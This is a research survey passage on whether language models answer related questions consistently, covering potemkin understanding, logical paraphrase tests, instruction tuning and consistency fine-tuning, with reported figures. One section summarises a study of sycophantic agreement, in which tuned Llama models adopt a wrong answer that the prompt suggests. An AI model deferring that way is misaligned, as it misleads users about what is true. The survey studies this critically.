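A model can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe a case where GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then recognized that its words did not rhyme. They named this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

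Mancoridis and colleagues start with why exams work for people. People tend to misunderstand a concept in one of a small number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and their own haikus wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only a person who interprets the concept correctly would answer without error. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but applies the concept wrongly elsewhere. Exams designed for people would then be invalid tests of the model's understanding.

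They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they were wrong on about 28% of questions about whether something was an example of the concept, and on 40% of the tasks that required writing an example or editing one. (The paper reports 55% for the first task because it doubles the error rate, so that 100% corresponds to guessing.)

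A model could fail in this way because it has one wrong idea of the concept or because it has several that conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge, in a separate query, whether it was an example. They call the rate of mismatches incoherence.

In a further test, they gave each model exam questions. When it answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. The researchers also had it grade deliberately wrong answers, so that a model could not succeed by approving everything. In one case, Claude gave a correct answer about third cousins and then rejected it. The table gives both mismatch rates without the paper's doubling:

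| Model | Own examples judged differently | Own answers to related questions graded differently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Average of nine models | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues treat the second rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a mismatch also occurs when a model accidentally writes a correct answer instead of the incorrect one it was supposed to write, or invents an ambiguous question. The two rates also differ widely for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, were almost always consistent about examples but did worse than GPT-4o on the related questions. The two rates therefore probably don't measure a single tendency to hold conflicting ideas.

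*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human comparison. It argues that a correct definition does not prove understanding in people either, because students often memorize definitions they cannot apply. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly, and suggests that people would probably make fewer errors. It halves all the error rates from the first experiment to undo the paper's doubling, although the paper doubled only the rates for classification. Mancoridis and colleagues tested a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This answers the complaint that a definition alone is too easy, but without human participants it is unclear how unusual the pattern is.

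Incoherent answers also may not show that a model has conflicting representations. A model that answers without reasoning commits to each word as it generates it, and may be able to detect a failed rhyme only once the line is complete. The low incoherence of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering, fits this explanation. Reasoning cannot be the only factor, though, since even without it Gemini 2.0 Flash judged only about 5% of its examples differently.

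### Logical reformulations

Gu and Chen built their 350 families of questions from seven kinds of logical problem, with 50 families of each. Their reformulations include double negation, the passive voice and the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". They ran the models in April 2026. The table shows the share of families in which GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly, with its reasoning setting off and at its highest level:

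| Kind of problem | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("Is it not the case that it is not true that …?") | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies (such as inferring rain from wet ground) | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws ("not both" means "at least one is not") | 100% | 100% |
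| Inference in several steps | 100% | 100% |
| All families | 86.6% | 86.6% |

With 50 families of each kind, the margin of error on the 50% score is about 14 points either way, much smaller than the improvement on nested negation. That improvement also suggests that the original failures came from misinterpreting the question, since the facts were as simple as whether cats are mammals.

The drop on quantifiers has a different cause. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong. They describe this as excessive caution, but GPT-5.4 may have applied a stricter logic than the answer key. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not entail that some unicorn has a horn, because there may be no unicorns. In either case, a model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five questions in a family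 would fail this test without contradicting itself.

Other models passed between 60% and 97% of the families. OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons, passed 96.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 89.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 86.9%. High reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate from 60.3% to 85.4%, but prompting it to think step by step raised the rate only to 61.7%.

Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes cause inconsistency while surface changes do not. GPT-5.4-mini's results support this. It answered both the original question and its contrapositive correctly in 72.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% for the original and its passive version. The other companies' models do not show this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive (94.3%) than on the contrapositive (95.9%), and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well on both.

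### Dates, maps and family trees

A model also contradicts itself if it places A before B, B before C and C before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for such loops by asking models to compare every pair of items in a set, in both orders. One test used three sets of 20 dated items, and another used the positions of 20 US cities. The researchers drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can stand in a line with every arrow pointing forwards. For N items, the inconsistency score is

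backward arrows ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Finding the line with the fewest backward arrows takes too much computation, so Lin and colleagues used an approximate method, which can make a model look somewhat less consistent than it is.

They also gave the models ten relationships among 11 people in an invented family and asked for all the others. In this test they counted errors by comparing the answers with the true family tree, and did not count contradictions.

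| Model | Inconsistency on dates | Inconsistency on cities | Errors on the family tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–14% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1–10% | 0–1% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 4–15% | about 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21–63% | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24–27% | 26–82% | 69% |

The highest inconsistency scores may depend more on how a model replies than on what it has stored. A model that gave the same reply to every question, whichever item came first, would produce one backward arrow for each pair and score 100%. Qwen3-235B made few errors on the family tree, so its 75% on cities is unlikely to come from a general inability to track relationships. Lin and colleagues report that many models also made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, so a model may have stored both cities' positions correctly and still put them in the wrong order.

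Some errors on the family tree were real contradictions. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

GPT-4o's error rate on questions about an invented map depended heavily on how the prompt described the map. The model made no errors when the prompt gave the coordinates of every point, but about 72% of its answers were wrong when the prompt gave each point's position only relative to the one before. Working out the coordinates then required a long chain of additions, which o4-mini handled with at most 3% errors.

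### Conflicts that come from the test

A model can give conflicting answers even if it has stored nothing contradictory, and a test that uses only questions and answers often cannot show whether it has. Answers can conflict because a paraphrase changed the question. For example, Gu and Chen's passive version of "Is the ground wet?" is "Is the ground made wet?", which could be read as asking about a cause. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of their question pairs, with 92–98% agreement that both questions asked the same thing. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning, 23% of sets of five would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. However, many faulty paraphrases would not change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks, so faulty paraphrases probably explain only part of the inconsistency they found.

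The form of a question can also favour a particular reply. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compares "incorrect" with "not correct" in otherwise identical questions, so any difference in the answers must come from the form. Replies can also be ambiguous, since "No" in response to "Is the ground not wet?" could mean that the ground is wet or that it isn't. Gu and Chen accept only the first reading. The models still gave the expected answers to both this kind of question and its original in 92–99% of families, so the ambiguity accounts for few of the failures in that test.

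Random variation is hard to remove. Faghih and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely token, which should give the same answer every time. But Ahn and Yin cite a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 10% between identical runs under settings meant to prevent variation. Small rounding differences in the computation can change a token. To tell whether rewording a question affects the answer, researchers need to compare how often the answer changes after rewording with how often it changes when they repeat the original question.

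### The same error every time

Agreement between answers still gives some indication of whether they are right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several ways of measuring this agreement across 16 models. Their own method adds a sentence before the question that is on the same topic but doesn't help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They compared 30 answers given with the added sentence to 30 given without it. The table scores each method by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.50.

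| Method | Arithmetic | Short factual questions | High school statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated samples | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Agreement between paraphrases | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Stability when the context changes | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Agreement between repeated samples was a useful guide to whether an answer was correct in arithmetic and on short factual questions, but barely better than chance in statistics. It also made models look more reliable than they were. On the factual questions, the level of agreement differed from accuracy by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the method of Wu and colleagues.

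These methods work because most wrong answers vary between samples. They fail on self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* used four models and two sets of questions to test a standard method, which measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. The method scored 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers varied but 0.36–0.54 when they did not. It can do worse than guessing because some right answers vary slightly, so they look less reliable than an error that never changes.

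In Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* suggests common misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause but leaves the question open.

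A second model is a better check than more samples from the first. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This may be partly because the Llama model is five times larger and can answer more of the questions correctly. But even verifiers with 3 billion parameters helped detect a 7-billion-parameter model's errors when the researchers combined probes of both models' representations, so the benefit does not depend entirely on using a stronger model.

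## What ordinary instruction tuning does to consistency

Developers use instruction tuning to make a model follow requests, not to make its answers agree with each other. It could still improve consistency as a side effect, because the training examples often contain the same request in many wordings. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare a tuned model with its base model, the version before any fine-tuning.

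*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with ten instruction-tuned versions of it. LLaMA dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current models, so the size of instruction tuning's effect on consistency may be different today.

### Ten tuned versions of one model

Another research team had trained all ten versions with the same method and prompt format, so they differ mainly in their data. The datasets ranged from 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks to 210,000 examples in which ChatGPT talked to itself. Fierro and colleagues used three tests:

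- On ParaRel, the test of reworded facts, they measured how often a model's top answers matched.
- On BECEL, a set of classification tasks, the models classified sentence pairs before and after a change. A paraphrase should leave the classification as it was, and a negation should change it.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the researchers measured the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across three wordings of the instructions.

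| Measure | Base model | Ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, consistency across paraphrases | 81.9% | 80.5–84.8% |
| BECEL, consistency under paraphrase | 84.7% | 84.8–89.4% |
| BECEL, consistency under negation | 42.3% | 42.8–51.9% |
| MMLU, spread across instructions | 1.6 points | 0.2–1.1 points |

At best, instruction tuning reduced the inconsistency rate by about a sixth, from 18.1% to 15.2% on paraphrased facts (ParaRel) and from 57.7% to 48.1% under negation. These two results came from different training datasets. The version trained on examples with written-out reasoning did best under negation, but its inconsistency rate on ParaRel was 18.1%, the same as the base model's.

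Some of the changes on ParaRel may be noise. Fierro and colleagues ran the test with three prompts, and the base model's consistency had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across them, so they treat only larger differences as significant. By that rule, six of the ten tuned versions improved, by 1.9 to 2.9 points, and none got worse. The other four ranged from 1.4 points below the base model to 1.1 points above it. A standard deviation based on three values is only a rough guide, and doubling the threshold would leave just one improvement. The gains probably do not come from knowing more facts, because accuracy hardly changed. It was 71.8% for the base model and 69.6–73.6% for the tuned versions.

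Before the BECEL test, the researchers fine-tuned every model, including the base model, on each classification task. The scores therefore show how much instruction tuning helps a model that later receives task training, not how the models compare without that training. Consistency under negation also varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence entails another, the base model was consistent 47% of the time and all ten tuned versions did better. On SNLI, which asks the same kind of question, the base model was already consistent 83% of the time and six tuned versions did worse.

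The smaller spread on MMLU is in average accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. The base model also answered only 31.1% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Fierro and colleagues repeated the tests on two other pairs of models. Google's T5-XL became more consistent on ParaRel after tuning, from 75.5% to 80.1%. Falcon 7B became less consistent, from 76.2% to 72.2%, possibly because the prompts did not suit it. A summary table in the paper puts consistency under negation above 99% for all four models. This contradicts the paper's results for the individual tasks, which average 28% for T5, 66% for tuned T5, 35% for Falcon and 40% for tuned Falcon.

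### What changed inside the models

To explain the gains, Fierro and colleagues examined the three steps of factual recall that Geva and colleagues described. The model gathers associations with the subject, then brings in the relation, then extracts the answer.

For the first step, they used Geva and colleagues' measure, the share of a subject's 50 top-scoring tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Every tuned version had a higher share than the base model, so tuning seems to improve recall of a subject's attributes. Better recall cannot be the whole explanation for greater consistency, because versions that did not become more consistent also had higher shares.

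Fierro and colleagues looked for where the network represents the relation by comparing pairs of statements that shared only a relation with pairs that shared nothing. The two kinds of pair differed most in layers 3 to 8. In those layers, the tuned versions were on average no better than the base model at separating paraphrases from unrelated statements, so the researchers found no evidence that tuning improves the representation of the relation.

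For the last step, Fierro and colleagues counted how often the final answer was the top token in an attention layer's update. The base model had one of the highest rates. Among the tuned versions, the rate correlated with consistency at 0.65 to 0.93 in seven of the layers from 13 to 21. They conclude that the base model is less consistent because it recalls fewer attributes of the subject, while some tuned versions lose the benefit of better recall because they extract answers less reliably.

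The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not alter either step to see whether consistency changed. The tuned versions also differ by only 4.3 points on ParaRel, so noise in a few scores could affect the correlations.

On ParaRel, the models' final representations of paraphrases were more similar to each other than those of unrelated statements, and tuning widened this gap. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.47 for the base model and 0.51 to 0.63 for the tuned versions. But a wider gap did not reliably lead to matching answers. Across the ten versions, the paper's figures give a correlation of only about 0.1 between the gap and consistency.

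### The problem of giving both models the same prompt

Fierro and colleagues gave the base and tuned models different prompts, which could account for part of the difference. On ParaRel, the base model received either the bare statement or one introduced by a phrase such as "Everyone knows that". The tuned models received the statement in a chat format, with an instruction such as "Please finish the sentence." Asking a model to complete a sentence may itself make the answers more uniform.

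Using the chat format for both the base and instruction-tuned models would not be fair either. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, because it had not learned the markers that separate the speakers.

Another option is to include a solved example, which shows either model what kind of answer to give. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, tested this with an index of how much the probability of a response changes when the wording of the prompt changes. For a response y to wording A, and another wording B, they calculate

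sensitivity = |log P(y given A) − log P(y given B)| ÷ number of tokens in y

and average this over all pairs of wordings. If a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after one wording and 40% after another, the sensitivity is log 2, or 0.69. The table shows the averages for paraphrased MMLU questions:

| | Base, no example | Tuned, no example | Base, one example | Tuned, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
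| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.085 |

The tuned version of Llama 2 was less sensitive than its base model when the prompt contained no example, but more sensitive when it contained one. Some of a base model's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from uncertainty about what form the answer should take, which an example removes without training.

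### Tests in which tuned models were more sensitive

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions on MMLU and on open-ended instructions from Alpaca. When the prompt included no solved examples, the tuned version was more sensitive to paraphrases in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest increase in sensitivity was for OLMo 7B on MMLU, from 0.189 to 0.831. But the tuned version was less sensitive to changes in the prompt's layout in six of eight comparisons.

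The index rises if a model gives the same answer with a different level of confidence or expresses the same content in different words, so a higher index does not necessarily mean more contradictions. For example, a model that strongly prefers one phrasing could have a high index without contradicting itself.

The released chat models were also trained on human preferences, so instruction tuning may not account for all of the increase. To separate the two effects, the researchers tuned Llama 2 and Mistral only on FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Llama 2's sensitivity to paraphrases of open-ended instructions rose from 0.252 to 0.267, compared with 0.66 for the released chat model. Most of the chat model's increase must therefore come from its preference training or from differences in its instruction data. Still, FLAN tuning did not reduce sensitivity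 to paraphrases in either model on either test.

The training loss may matter too. Instruction tuning normally counts errors in predicting the response but not the prompt. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the two parts separate weights and trained 525 models with different combinations. They report that models trained with the usual loss often had limited robustness to changes in the prompt, and that a moderate weight on the response improved it.

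*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) also found that tuned models were more sensitive to paraphrases. It compared Pythia base models with Dolly models, which are instruction-tuned versions of Pythia. The models had to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract describes a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. The KL divergence between paraphrases, which measures how much the probabilities of the four options changed, stayed below 0.15 for the base models but exceeded 1.0 for the Dolly models.

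These figures exaggerate how consistent the base models were. Both groups were right 21–25% of the time, no better than guessing, and the base models gave all four options nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a base model gives the options 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% after one wording, and 24%, 25%, 25% and 26% after another. Its top answer changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.002. If a tuned model goes from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%, its top answer changes in the same way, but the KL divergence is 1.17.

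The base models had no such advantage on another of the study's measures. The correlation between the probabilities given after different paraphrases was below 0.2 for both base and tuned models, so neither group ranked the options consistently. The study gives better evidence that tuning made the models overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for Pythia 7B and 36 for the Dolly model of the same size.

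Instruction tuning has no clear effect on how much paraphrasing changes a model's average accuracy. *Say It Another Way* (2025) measured this change in base and tuned versions of MPT, Falcon and Llama 3 on MMLU and a test of social bias, using two sets of paraphrases for each test. The change was smaller for the tuned version in seven of the twelve comparisons and larger in five.

### Biases that tuning leaves in place

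Instruction tuning may also fail to remove biases that a model learned in pretraining. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial models on yes-or-no questions, replacing words with synonyms or antonyms or adding expressions that seek agreement, like "isn't it?". Many models answered "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and antonyms caused particular difficulty. Later training did not fully remove some of these tendencies, which were already present in pretrained models.

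Fine-tuning can even strengthen such a bias. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why a model adopts a wrong answer that appears in the prompt. It gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same neutral statement, "The answer is …", although only the tuned version received it in a chat format. The base model already had attention components that carry a stated answer into the response. Post-training strengthened these components but left those that retrieve the model's own answer almost unchanged. This could make a tuned model's answer depend more on what the prompt suggests, even though the model can still retrieve the right one.

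### Few comparisons on recent models

Few published studies compare the consistency of base and tuned versions of models from 2025 or 2026. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) notes that most existing analyses compare different models instead of testing the same model before and after fine-tuning. Choi tested Qwen3 models from 2025 and two older models before and after fine-tuning, but all of them had already received instruction tuning. The results therefore show the effect of further training on a single task, not of instruction tuning itself.

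The task was to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each fine-tuning run used one fixed instruction, either a short one or one with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings and scored how well they ranked the passages. The table gives the standard deviation of this score across the ten wordings, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100:

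| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

Fine-tuning clearly made the two smaller Qwen3 models more stable, even with only one wording in the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model was already much more stable, and neither training instruction changed its stability by a statistically significant amount. The effects of the two instructions did differ reliably from each other, however, so the wording that developers choose for fine-tuning can affect how well a model handles other wordings. If larger models generally have less room to improve, the gains that Fierro and colleagues found in LLaMA may overstate what instruction tuning does for current models.

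The scoring method also affected whether fine-tuning seemed to make a model less stable. On a second task, judging whether products match a search, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters generated its answers as text. The standard deviation of its accuracy across ten wordings rose after fine-tuning from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, the standard deviation went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38, so the apparent loss of stability disappeared. Formatting errors do not explain the difference, because the model produced a valid answer more than 99.8% of the time on average.

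## Fine-tuning for consistency

Ordinary fine-tuning scores each answer separately, so it can't penalize a model for contradicting an answer it gave to another question. Consistency tuning scores the answers to related questions together. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models this way and shows that many existing methods fit one general formula.

### The consistency objective

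The training algorithm adjusts the weights to maximize

ordinary score + λ × average φ

The ordinary score is the one the developer would use without the consistency term, such as the log probability of example answers or the reward from a grader. The function φ (phi) compares a model's answers to related questions. It is 0 if the answers agree as they should and −1 if they don't, so its average is minus the inconsistency rate. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much consistency counts. If λ is 0.5, cutting the inconsistency rate by 10 percentage points raises the total score by 0.05.

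For paraphrases, the answers should match. Suppose a user asks in two wordings which network first aired *Seinfeld*. The model answers NBC 80% of the time and ABC 20% of the time to the first wording, but NBC 40% and ABC 60% to the second. The chance that two answers match is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%

The average φ is therefore −0.56. It would be 0 if the model always answered NBC, which is correct, or always answered ABC, which is wrong. Only the ordinary score can favour NBC over ABC, and only if the training data or the grader has the right answer.

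This version of the formula also rewards certainty. If the model answered NBC 80% of the time to both wordings, its probabilities would match exactly, yet two random answers would still differ 32% of the time, and the formula would penalize the difference. Training can remove that penalty only by making the model always give the same answer. If the model doesn't know a birthday, it has to guess the same date every time, so its error no longer shows up as inconsistency. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by training BERT with a loss that compared its probabilities across wordings rather than its sampled answers.

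For contradictory statements, the answers should differ. Pres and colleagues' example is a model that has learned the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". It should then reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Suppose it answers "true" 90% of the time to the first statement and 70% to the second. The chance that it accepts exactly one of them is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%

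so the average φ is −0.66. If training lowers the 70% to 10%, the chance rises to 82% and φ to −0.18.

The example also illustrates how easily a rule can be wrong. Both statements are in fact false, since Meiji's son succeeded him and the feudal order ended early in his reign. A model that rejected both would be right and would not contradict itself, but Pres and colleagues' rule would give it −1. Their rule suits a statement and its exact negation, because exactly one of those is true. Statements that merely exclude each other call for a looser rule:

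| Model's answers | φ for exact negations | φ for statements that exclude each other |
|---|---|---|
| True, true | −1 | −1 |
| True, false | 0 | 0 |
| False, true | 0 | 0 |
| False, false | −1 | 0 |

### Logical rules as a loss

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, built a loss that works for any rule in propositional logic. It is −log of the probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule. One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. A model breaks this rule only by accepting that a daffodil is a flower and denying that it is mortal. If it accepts the first statement with 90% probability and the second with 60%, then

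probability that the rule holds = 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64%

loss = −log 0.64 ≈ 0.45

Raising the model's probability for the second statement from 60% to 95% would cut the loss to about 0.05. Lowering its probability that a daffodil is a flower from 90% to 10% would cut the loss to 0.04, because a model that denies this can't break a rule about flowers. Calanzone and colleagues can prevent the model from reducing the loss this way by adding known facts. If their database records that a daffodil is a flower, the loss counts only the case where the model accepts both statements. That case has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and the loss falls only if that probability rises.

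The calculation treats the model's answers about different facts as independent. The number of combinations of answers doubles with each added fact, so Calanzone and colleagues first convert each rule into a compact circuit that computes the sum efficiently. On one of their datasets, converting a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

Calanzone and colleagues report that with few training facts, this loss made models more accurate and more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning on facts did. The models also outperformed systems that use a separate logic program to correct a model's answers. Some of the benefit extended to new facts that resembled the training facts, but this transfer is reliable only when the rule holds for the new case. The researchers expect a model trained on "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" to infer that a cockerel can fly, but the same inference about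 a penguin would be false, even though it is consistent.

### Four trials

Other methods leave the loss unchanged and choose the training data for consistency. Li and colleagues, who measured how often models reject their own answers, fine-tuned a model on the cases where its answer and its judgment of that answer agreed. In deductive closure training (2024), a model generates statements that follow from or contradict a set of facts, then trains on a consistent subset of those statements. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) first trained models on reworded instructions, then used the models' own judgments to reward the better of several similar responses.

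Four trials from 2025 and 2026 show in more detail what such training achieves. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 2 models and Gemma 2B to check a claim against a list of facts in the prompt. The training data contained true claims, false versions of them, and pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or", with correct yes-or-no answers. Ghosh and colleagues relied on the fact that a model can't contradict itself if it judges every claim and every combination correctly, so they did not reward agreement directly.

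Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used GPT-4 to produce training data for two smaller models. GPT-4 wrote four paraphrases of each question, answered them, and shortened each answer to one or two words. For each paraphrase, it then chose from these short answers and the original correct answer. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models on the results. They measured consistency with a classifier that scores how far one answer entails another. Its scores correlated at 0.73 with human judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing.

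In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions. During training, Choi instructed the models to restate the question, paraphrase it, and check that they would choose the same option for the paraphrase. Choi tested each question in three wordings, with the options in eight different orders, and calculated how much accuracy varied between wordings. Choi reports this variation as a logarithm, which the table below converts back into the average standard deviation in percentage points.

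In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a model to write difficult paraphrases, rewarding those that kept the meaning, differed from each other and caused another model to answer wrongly. They call it a "hallucination" when a model answers the original question correctly but a paraphrase incorrectly. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and tested it with up to eight paraphrases of each question.

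| Trial | Model | What the score measures | Before | After | Did accuracy rise too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Average of three models | Consistency rate | 74% | 88% | Yes, from 69% to 88% |
| Raj and colleagues, LoRA | Llama 2 7B | Entailment between answers | 0.22 | 0.27 | Yes, from 50% to 53% |
| Raj and colleagues, all weights | Llama 3 8B | Entailment between answers | 0.22 | 0.53 | Similarity to the reference answers did not change |
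| Choi, general knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | Variation between wordings | 22 points | 16 points | Yes, from 78% to 80% |
| Choi, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | Variation between wordings | 26 points | 20 points | No, it fell from 74% to 69% |
| Yu and colleagues, SimpleQuestions | Qwen3 8B | Questions right in every wording | 6% | 17% | Yes, from 21% to 26% |
| Yu and colleagues, PopQA | Qwen3 8B | Questions right in every wording | 4% | 8% | Yes, from 14% to 17% |

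### How much of the gain comes from consistency tuning

Scores improved in every row, but some of the improvement has causes other than training for consistency. Raj and colleagues also fine-tuned their models without the Chain of Guidance data, and this alone raised Llama 3's score from 0.22 to 0.50. Including that data added only another 0.03. Across both models and both training sets, ordinary fine-tuning of all weights accounts for 81–90% of the gain. A model that has learned to answer briefly and in a fixed style may score higher simply because such answers can differ in fewer ways.

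Human ratings of the Llama 2 model trained with LoRA suggest a small but real benefit. Both answers were correct in 32.6% of answer pairs before training, 32.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.7% after training on the Chain of Guidance data. Raj and colleagues did not report human ratings for the models with the largest gains, in which they had trained all the weights.

Choi's results for Llama may partly reflect how he chose the questions. The benchmark contains only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, answering one or two of the three wordings correctly in every order of the options. Almost any change to that model could make it look more consistent on these questions, even if it became less consistent on others. The two models not used to select the questions improved less on general knowledge. The variation fell from 15.8 to 13.8 points for Mistral 7B and from 13.9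 to 13.2 for Qwen3 4B. On mathematics, it rose from 15.1 to 16.3 points for Mistral. A comparison with models fine-tuned on the same questions without the paraphrase check would help separate these effects.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly in at least one wording before fine-tuning, and 6.1% in every wording. The difference, 32.2%, is the share of questions with both right and wrong answers. After fine-tuning, that share was 18.5%. The share answered correctly in every wording rose by 10.8 points, while the share answered correctly in at least one fell by 2.9. On balance, about four fifths of the questions that stopped having mixed answers became consistently right and one fifth became consistently wrong, so most of the gain came from questions the model could already answer in some wordings. Yu and colleagues call the experiment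 preliminary, and they did not compare it with fine-tuning on the original wordings alone.

High consistency before training can also be misleading. In Ghosh and colleagues' trial, Gemma was 98% consistent but only 75% accurate on "or" claims from the NELL database. A model that answered yes to everything would be perfectly consistent on such claims, since "A or B" is true whenever A and B are. It would also be 75% accurate if the four combinations of true and false parts were equally common. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's consistency on these claims to 87% and raised its accuracy to 88%. The drop in consistency may therefore mean that Gemma had stopped favouring "yes".

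### Whether the gains carry over

Fine-tuning should make a model more consistent even on questions unlike those in its training data if the model has learned a general rule, but only on questions in the same format if it has learned a format. Most of the trials tested modest transfer, to new facts or datasets.

Ghosh and colleagues trained only on claims from the Freebase database, but the models also improved on claims from two other databases. On simple facts from one of these, NELL, the consistency of Llama 2 7B rose from 44% to 88%. Consistency usually rose on longer claims too, such as "A and either B or C", but accuracy did not always rise with it. On NELL claims of this form, Llama 2 13B became more consistent (75% to 85%) and slightly less accurate (42% to 38%), although Ghosh and colleagues write that accuracy always rose on such claims.

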